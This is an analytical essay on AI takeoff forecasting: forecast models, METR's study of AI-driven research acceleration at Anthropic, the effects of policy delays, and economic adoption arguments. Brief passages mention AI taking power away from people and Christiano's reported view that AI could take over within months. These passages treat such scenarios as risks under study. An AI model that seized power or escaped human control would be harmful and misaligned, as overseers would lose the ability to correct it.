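- **Interpolation.** The forecast estimated how useful AI would be at each point between 2025's systems and a superhuman coder. A bug made the values in between too high, and the method of filling them in was too optimistic even without the bug.

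Neither mistake directly undermines the one-year takeoff forecast, since Kokotajlo and Lifland had tried to allow for diminishing returns when estimating how long humans would take without AI. But the mistakes show how easily this kind of model can overestimate AI's help.

#### A model with eight inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 inputs. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a version with eight, described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa objected that one input in the larger model, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought researchers had defined the time horizon too loosely to determine that input's value, and preferred to start from estimates of how much AI already helps.

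Kwa's model uses deliberately cautious assumptions. AI never automates all of AI research, and the tasks left to people always limit the pace. The model still reaches 99% automation in 2032 in the median case, and in most simulations AI research produces 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035. The sensitivity Kwa criticized is a good reason to distrust precise dates from the larger model, but much simpler assumptions also lead to very powerful AI in the 2030s.

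#### Grading the scenario against events

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress since April 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. For example, the best score on a test of software engineering in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. But OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By August, with more data, the group estimated a pace of 70% to 90%.

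At 65% of the scenario's pace, its one-year takeoff would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff with the AI Futures Model lengthened it to two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030. But the pace before automation is weak evidence about the length of takeoff, which depends on how strongly AI speeds up its own development afterwards.

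Second Thoughts, a blog, questioned the 65%. The group's own estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that matters most for takeoff, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The overall grade came mostly from measures such as test scores and data centre construction. A reply pointed out that revenue had since passed the scenario's prediction. Revenue is a better sign than test scores of whether people find AI useful, but it does not show that AI can do research.

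*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) raised a similar objection to forecasts based on the time horizon. Data from inside OpenAI and Google showed AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts implied. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or an extrapolation of METR's results would predict. If AI's performance in real work lags behind its test results in this way, full automation of coding may come later than the tests suggest, though the lag alone does not show how long the rest of takeoff would last.

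### Objections to the length of takeoff

The length of takeoff is uncertain mainly because of research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland believed that better taste could eventually make research at least 1,000 times as productive as it is with the best human researchers. They reasoned that the returns to better taste do not seem to fall sharply at the top of the human range, and that people are probably far from the limits of intelligence. Both points are plausible, but neither shows how large the gain would be. If even perfect judgement could get only ten times as much from each experiment, a shortage of chips would hold up progress long before superintelligence.

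Kwa's model leaves out this kind of superhuman taste, so METR presents it as a forecast of arrival, not takeoff, and notes that takeoff could be faster if taste made research much more efficient. But the model's curve still contains a gap in effective compute like the one Davidson estimated. To go from automating 50% of AI research to 73%, AI needs between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Each such increase multiplies the odds, meaning the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks, by about 2.7. Going from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to 99% (99 to 1) takes six such increases, or roughly four to 11 orders of magnitude.

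Davidson's best guess for all cognitive tasks was four years, and his median for the whole step from 20% to 100% of AI research tasks was five years. Kwa assumed that AI could already do between a quarter and a half of AI research in January 2026, so automating the rest, up to 99%, takes more than six years, even though computing power and software improve quickly. Without exceptional research taste, recent growth rates lead to a takeoff of several years.

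The link between AI research and other work is another weak point. The AI Futures Model simulates progress in AI research in detail, but the AI Futures Project describes the model's translation of that progress into general abilities as very rough. The dates for top-expert-dominating AI, where Davidson's interval ends, depend on this translation, and progress in AI research may not carry over quickly to other fields.

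In the first version of the model, better algorithms also took effect without the delay of training a new AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) corrected this by simulating the leading company's training runs, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast that August, manually adjusted both ends of the range for the step from automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI. He suspected that real research had more steps that must happen one after another, so he gave each simulation a 25% chance of having a minimum takeoff of six months. He also capped most simulations at two, five or ten years to allow for AI improving chip production. These adjustments are guesses, but they show that the model can make the shortest takeoffs too short because it omits some delays, and the longest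 too long because it omits automated chip-making.

### The forecasts of 2026

Before the new model appeared, Kokotajlo's dates had been moving later. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), his median was 2028 when the scenario came out, the end of 2029 by that August, and around 2030 in November 2025. During 2026 the forecasts moved the other way. These are the median dates for an automated coder:

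| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributed the April change mostly to faster progress in coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated that the time horizon was doubling every five and a half months, but now estimate four and four and a half months, respectively. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an automated coder would need from three years to one. Their dates for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier, so their estimates of the length of takeoff hardly changed.

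#### Starting from uplift

By August the group shared some of the critics' doubts about the time horizon. It was unclear what task length corresponds to replacing all programmers, or whether any finite length does. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added estimates of the date based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

The uplift method tracks how far uplift is above 1, the level at which AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, assumed that the excess over 1 would double every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that puts the automated coder in May 2028.

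Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates, although he had chosen their inputs separately. This agreement makes his date slightly more credible, but it isn't evidence about how long takeoff will last, because the methods only estimate when it begins.

#### The November revision

In November 2026 the forecast dates moved much earlier. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on progress at Anthropic that AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

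They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending AI company staff's own estimates of uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending the growing speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
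| Keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps the AI Futures Model unchanged and discards the simulations that do not match METR's finding. If the simulations must also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moves later, because the effect of AI must be growing more slowly than in most of those that match METR's finding.

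All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Since they did not expect AI research to be fully automated before 2027, they implied at least the same chance that the step from automated AI research to all expert work would take under a year. This step is only the later part of the interval that Davidson measures, but it is the part furthest beyond anything researchers have observed.

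The revision deserves some caution because, although the methods agree fairly well, several use the same METR estimate, and much of the other evidence comes from one company. The filtered model relies on the few simulations that predicted a surprising observation. They may have done so for the wrong reasons, and the forecasters could not determine why the model had been so far off. Zvi put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought many people were only now reacting to evidence that had been available for months.

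### Estimating the effect of a delay

Even if the dates from a model of this kind are unreliable, forecasters can use it to estimate a policy's effect. They simulate AI progress with and without the policy and compare when each milestone arrives.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the forecasting model. He thought this estimate was slightly too low.

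The effect is so small because most progress in the model comes from software, and the company's researchers and existing AI systems keep improving its algorithms during the delay. A run that starts six weeks late can use these better methods and make up most of the lost time.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a company may use a new AI model to develop more capable ones. Lifland compared the effects, assuming that the rule applied to every improvement throughout takeoff:

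| Policy | Delay to superhuman AI researcher | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period has more effect because each new AI starts helping with research later, which delays its successor, and these delays accumulate. The longer waiting period would add roughly one and a half to three months to the time between the two milestones, and the 14-day one would add about two weeks. Lifland supported the idea but wanted a longer wait, and preferred limits on the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

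These estimates have wide ranges and depend on how much of AI progress comes from software. If progress depended mainly on large training runs, postponing one would delay takeoff by far more than two or three days. The comparison between policies is more reliable than the number of days because, under a wide range of assumptions, a rule that delays every round of improvement should slow takeoff more than a pause before one training run.

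## How much AI is already speeding up AI research

Forecasts of a short takeoff rely on AI speeding up its own development. Until 2026, the evidence for this speedup was mostly guesses by people who worked with AI. The best measurement so far comes from METR, an AI evaluation group that spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic does its research.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, four METR researchers studied whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether anything would soon stop progress from accelerating further. They published the results on 5 November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

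Zvi, who quotes the report at length, lists what Anthropic showed them. The list includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's training methods had become, staff numbers, figures for computing power, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. The researchers also interviewed about 15 key members of staff. Anthropic turned down a small number of their requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

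The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of AI ability, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The score of Anthropic's best models had been rising by about 15 points a year. From October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on how METR estimated the difficulty of the test questions. Under other assumptions, the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team had some disagreements about this, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

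The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. The company had published a lower figure of 1.7 with its Claude Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer internal models. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and had otherwise kept improving at its old pace. The internal models make that reading hard to defend, but outsiders cannot test them.

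Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up their work mainly by assisting them and did little research entirely on its own. One researcher said AI made him willing to try more ideas, because some used to take a day or two just to code and run. Others had AI monitor running experiments, and some gave AI agents ten ideas at once.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new algorithmic ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This is relevant to the objection that scarce computing power for experiments would prevent a software intelligence explosion. But METR was not confident in its conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the project. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion.

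### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which would have been the most obvious other explanation. But it thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Other evidence supports that last point. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), Anthropic credited human research, not help from AI, for the gains in Claude Mythos Preview, an early 2026 model that was a large advance on its predecessor. Progress had also sped up once before because of models that reason step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that these models had improved two to three times as fast as other models on three of its four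 measures, while the fourth showed no acceleration. METR compared the past year with a period that began before reasoning models existed and ended well after they appeared, so some of the 1.9 may come from that older change. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration, though they left open how much was due to AI. Their finding is consistent with METR's, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without its training compute growing faster.

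A short calculation reproduces the AI Futures Project's estimate that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1. The pace rose from 1 to 1.9, an increase of 0.9.
2. AI accounts for 80% of the increase, and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
3. With AI's contribution alone, the pace would be 1 + 0.72 ≈ 1.7.

This figure covers only AI's contribution, while the 1.7 that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 covered acceleration from all causes. Treating the 80% as a share of a multiplication instead of a sum makes little difference, since 1.9^0.8 is also about 1.7. The guess of 80% matters more, because if AI accounted for only half of the acceleration, its contribution alone would give a pace of 1.45.

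In the AI Futures Project's reconstruction of *AI 2027*, AI first speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in about April 2027. If the estimate is right, Anthropic reached that speedup about five months earlier. The estimate was the group's biggest reason for moving its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

### What share of research that would imply

Davidson's model offers a way to translate the speed-up into a share of research tasks. In its formula, if AI does a share x of the tasks and people move to the rest, research output rises by a factor of between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. Setting each of these equal to 1.7 gives:

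lowest share = 1 − 1.7^(−1/3) ≈ 16%

highest share = 1 − 1/1.7 ≈ 41%

The lower figure applies if AI does vastly more work on its tasks than people used to do, and the higher figure applies if AI only keeps pace with the work people do on their own tasks. The table shows the results for the other values that would not have surprised METR, still assuming that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration.

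| Overall pace compared with before | Pace from AI's contribution alone | Share of research tasks AI would be doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 7% to 19% |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 16% to 41% |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 27% to 62% |

Davidson thought AI might be able to do 40% of the tasks in AI research when takeoff begins. A share of 41% would therefore put Anthropic's late-2026 models close to the start of takeoff, while 16% would put them before it.

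These percentages are only a rough reading, because they assume that progress is proportional to research input. That leaves out at least two things, and allowing for either of them raises the share:

- **Growth in computing power.** Forethought attributed about half of recent AI progress to more computing power, which AI research assistants do little to speed up. If only the other half accelerates, software has to improve 2.4 times as fast for the total to reach 1.7. The share is then 25% to 58%.
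- **Losses from parallel work.** If progress rises only with labour to the power of 0.4, as in Epoch AI's estimate from Stockfish, a pace of 1.7 takes 3.8 times as much labour. The share is then 36% to 73%.

With both corrections, the share would be 52% to 89%. That is hard to believe of a company where, as METR understood it, AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Either AI's true effect is smaller than 1.7, or the formula fits the situation poorly. The formula assumes that each task is done either by AI or by people, but at Anthropic AI seems to help people with many tasks and fully take over few.

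### What staff say about their own work

Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a company by the same amount.

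The second reason can account for a large difference. Suppose AI makes 45% of the work on a project 12 times as fast and leaves the other 55% unchanged. The project then takes 0.55 + 0.45 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.59 of the original time, so it goes only 1.7 times as fast. For example, writing the code for a training run faster doesn't shorten the run itself.

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's use of surveys in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and noted that its own research had shown how badly people judge such questions.

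Counts of engineers' output are not much more reliable. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a typical engineer at the company added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts code without measuring its quality.

The surveys are more useful for showing the direction of change. Shibu reports in *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (2025) that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers in August 2025, and they said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to AI. A year later, AI was writing a large majority of the code the company put into use.

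### Trials of coding speed

METR's doubts about self-reports come partly from a randomized trial it ran in 2025. Experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial tested the AI tools of early 2025, so its result is out of date. METR was already repeating the trial by the time of its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), newer models do seem to make programmers faster, but the method no longer gives a reliable figure. Participants must be willing to do some of their tasks without AI. As the tools improve, the programmers who gain most from them are the least willing to give them up, and those who do take part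 can hold back the tasks where AI would help most, so the trial misses the largest gains.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how quickly people finish separate coding tasks, not how much sooner a company gets a better model, which is what matters for takeoff.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR avoids the problem of self-reports by testing the AI itself. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. On 20 November 2026 METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

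A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. METR originally estimated a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, so the trend is now roughly twice as fast. *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR had suspected a faster trend as early as 2024. AI gave researchers much less help then, so something other than AI's help must explain at least part of the change.

The measurements are also imprecise, and they become less precise as tasks get longer. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the plausible range ran from five to 66 hours, according to Understanding AI. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only establish a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks at the time could measure, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026). The 27-hour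 figure comes from different tasks, so comparing it directly with these earlier figures can mislead.

### Naam's comparison with real work

Naam's objection to time-horizon forecasts draws on records of real work at AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI published monthly data on how often AI succeeded at tasks from OpenAI's own staff, grouped by task length. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI updated its figures in November.

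From these data, Naam finds that AI completed real tasks with 80% reliability only up to a length of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 16 minutes is higher than OpenAI's own figure because Naam adjusted it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for errors in the AI's tools. Extrapolations from test scores gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

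Some of this gap comes from how METR measures tasks. Its task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who already knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam attributes the rest to tests favouring tidy tasks with answers a computer can check, while real work is messy.

If the real task lengths grew as fast as METR's time horizon, they would close a 33-fold gap in five doublings, or about a year and a half. Naam's evidence of slower growth at OpenAI implies that the gap is widening. His evidence is the most important part of the argument for takeoff because it concerns the rate of improvement as well as the present level. But it rests on a few months of data from one company, which changed its method in the November update.

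AI could also speed up research a lot even if it reaches 80% reliability only on short tasks. A researcher who hands over dozens of 15-minute jobs a day can save a lot of time without trusting AI with anything that takes a week. Naam's figures are therefore stronger evidence that AI is not close to replacing researchers than that it isn't helping them.

#### Tests with checkable answers

The preference for checkable tasks affects METR's result at Anthropic too. Companies can train AI intensively on problems where a computer can check the answer, so scores on these problems may rise faster than the ability to choose a research direction. METR gives this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration.

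The index can also understate how useful a model is. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) describes an internal Anthropic model that scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5, about a month of progress. Yet Anthropic found it noticeably more useful, and models of this generation did much better on a test of how well they could substitute for the company's researchers. Zvi guesses that Anthropic didn't give the model the general skills the index measures because it was meant only for internal use.

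#### A smaller effect at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own research on the question two weeks after METR's report. According to Mother Jones, it used a measure similar to the one behind METR's figure of 1.9 and found only a small increase in the pace of its models' progress. Many OpenAI employees were nevertheless using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day in their work. Mother Jones also describes OpenAI's data as richer than the published part of METR's.

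If AI were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, a competitor that uses similar models heavily should see a similar acceleration. OpenAI's result therefore makes it more plausible that Anthropic was partly catching up, as Naam suggests. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the two companies may use AI differently and METR's figure depends on which internal models it includes.

### The missing evidence and Anthropic's reply

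METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and METR could say that information had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The published version still shows how internal models' scores rose, so readers can see where the 1.9 comes from. It omits METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and the main figures for research inputs, and it gives only part of the evidence for AI's contribution. The figures of 80% and 1.7 therefore depend mostly on METR's judgement. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust that judgement more than is ideal, and said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

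METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it can see only what they allow. Mother Jones reports that one of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer must withdraw from the work.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day the report came out that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints the reply in full. He thought AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that the size of the effect was hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would help other developers speed up too. He promised that Anthropic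 would publish its own analysis within weeks.

The second reason makes sense for details of training methods, but it is less convincing for totals such as the growth of research staff. Those totals would help outsiders judge METR's 80% figure, and competitors would learn little from them about how to build a better model.

Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had been rising for months. In August it said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed the risk report containing this statement and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In September Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Some outside forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In spring, Todd thought researchers had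 become more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, 2026). METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

### Christiano and Cotra

The report helped change the tone among people who had long studied takeoff. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, the leading defender of gradual takeoff, gave three days of talks and was interviewed at length by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Zvi, Christiano now thought that AI was on course for very rapid progress and could take over within six to 12 months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

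This changes his dates more than his theory. A pace that doubles over a year would fit the early part of the gradual but accelerating takeoff he sketched in 2021.

Davidson used Ajeya Cotra's estimates of how much training AGI needs. Cotra now works at METR but was not part of the team at Anthropic. After reading the team's report, she concluded that Anthropic had probably already crossed the line that its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". METR and Anthropic had both leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed it. Cotra also said that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

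Neither statement independently confirms METR's findings, because both came after the report and Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. According to Mother Jones, Cotra agreed with critics that the debate most urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

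## From what AI can do to what the economy uses

The speed-up METR measured inside Anthropic makes AI more capable, but the rest of the economy changes only when people use that AI. The three-to-five-year estimates are for what Davidson calls capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI could do. Impact takeoff, the growth in what AI actually does, could start later and take much longer.

### How delays change the length of takeoff

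Suppose AI could readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2033. When the economy really reaches those two marks depends on how long adoption takes at each end:

impact takeoff = capabilities takeoff + delay at the end − delay at the start

Adoption delays lengthen impact takeoff, the economy's move from 20% to 100% automation, only if they are longer for the last tasks than for the first. If adoption takes five years at both ends, impact takeoff runs from 2035 to 2038, which is later but no slower than it would be without the delays. If automation of the first fifth of tasks takes two years to spread and automation of the last tasks takes 20, impact takeoff lasts 21 years, from 2032 to 2053. If firms need four years to adopt weak, unreliable AI but only two to adopt later AI, it lasts one year, from 2034 to 2035.

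Davidson expects impact takeoff to be slower than capabilities takeoff, but AI well beyond human ability might remove the delays, either by speeding up its own adoption or by taking power away from people. Most of its effect on the world could then come suddenly, after years of little economic change. He also thinks AI that could kill everyone may arrive before AI is actually adding $10 trillion a year to world output.

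The measure of capability already includes some delays, because AI counts as able to "readily" perform a task only if organisations could adapt to it within a year. The measure leaves out delays from regulation, distrust and firms that don't make the change a priority. Davidson's 30% allowance for delays doesn't cover these either, because it concerns the development of AI, not its use elsewhere.

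### What slows adoption

Electricity is the usual precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, factories gained little from electric power. The gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe this history in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI may have to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm.

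Regulation and liability slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, and a doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot can be sued for malpractice. Some institutions change slowly even when everyone can see that delay does harm. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

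Distrust of AI is sometimes justified. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on the doctor's diagnosis.

Physical work is slow to automate for a related reason. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars also improve with practice, but their errors on the road can kill people, so developers had to expand testing in small steps, which took over two decades. Physical tasks don't count towards Davidson's 100% mark, but they limit how much the economy can grow once AI reaches it.

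Chips and electricity could also hold adoption back. Suppose AI could do all office work, but the world had only a hundredth of the chips needed to run enough copies. If the supply of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as it has recently, closing that gap would take five years. If software also became three times as efficient each year, it would take a little over two. New chips also need power stations and grid connections, which take years to build.

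Davidson replies that these delays are shortest in AI research and chip production, where they would slow takeoff most, because these industries don't deal with the public. A developer can use AI to run its experiments while hospitals are still deciding whether to buy it. Slow adoption elsewhere would then affect capabilities takeoff mainly through funding, since AI companies need revenue or patient investors to pay for the next generation of chips.

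### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. They divide progress into four stages: researchers invent new methods, companies turn them into products, individuals decide to use the products, and firms, laws and habits change in ways that make the use worthwhile. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does not raise the limits on the other three, so they think their argument holds even if AI improves arbitrarily fast.

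Their best evidence is that people often make little use of technology they already have. They once listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will reoffend or file an insurance claim. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

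Radiology is a common example. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. By mid-2025 the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and Prospect reports that the clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016.

The usage figures predate the AI agents of 2026, so they are a better guide to where adoption started than to where it is now. The comparison with electricity is also open to challenge. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this does not make AI continuous with past technologies. Electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them, whereas AI that could do the work of managers, consultants and programmers could plan a reorganisation, write the software for it and train the staff. It would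 be much harder for AI to shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, or to get a law through parliament.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize limits outside the AI so strongly. They deny that self-improving AI could remove those limits, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement happens. METR's findings at Anthropic make that concession more important than it was in 2025.

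Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't conflict with a short capabilities takeoff, since they expect slow effects even from fast progress. They think risks, like benefits, come from deploying AI rather than developing it. The economist Charles Jones disagrees about the risks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that one bad actor with an AI that is superhuman at programming could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such an attack wouldn't require the economy to reorganise around AI first.

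### Weak links in production

Jones is also the best-known defender of the view that AI's economic effects will be slow. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but that the person using it is not 100 million times more productive.

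He attributes this to weak links in production. A failed rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and better engines would not have saved it. Similarly, a firm that gets unlimited software still has to make, ship and sell its products.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn this into a formula. If AI comes to do work that now makes up a share s of GDP, and does it in unlimited amounts, output is multiplied by:

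(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and a lower value means stronger bottlenecks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Davidson's best guess for ρ, −0.5, is the same as a σ of about 0.67. The difference matters enormously:

| Work that AI does without limit | Output, σ = 0.3 | Output, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 times | 1.04 times |
| Half of all labour (a third of GDP) | 1.2 times | 2.25 times |
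| Half of GDP | 1.3 times | 4 times |
| 95% of GDP | 3.6 times | 400 times |

Jones and Tonetti use the second row as a rough stand-in for automating all cognitive work. But their formula holds the other tasks fixed, so it assumes that the people AI replaces produce nothing new. If all these people moved to the remaining work and were as productive there as the inputs already in use, output would rise to about 1.8 times its old level, even at a σ of 0.3. Some would move but many could not, at least not quickly, so the actual increase is probably between these two estimates.

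The formula also implies that most of the gain comes at the end. Output is only 3.6 times as high when AI does 95% of the work, but has no limit when AI does all of it. Similarly, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds that when full automation raises output 100-fold, stronger bottlenecks mean that more of the rise comes from the last tasks. Weak links are therefore a reason to expect AI to affect GDP late rather than steadily. A country could be most of the way through a capabilities takeoff with little sign of it in its GDP figures.

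#### Two growth paths

To measure past automation for their growth forecast, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. They call this measurement "heroic". By this count, machines did 33% of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

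In their model, automation produces more ideas, and ideas produce more automation. The result depends on how much faster machines improve than people do:

| | As in private business since 1950 | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead in annual productivity growth | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
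| Level of income | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | grows without limit before 2060 |

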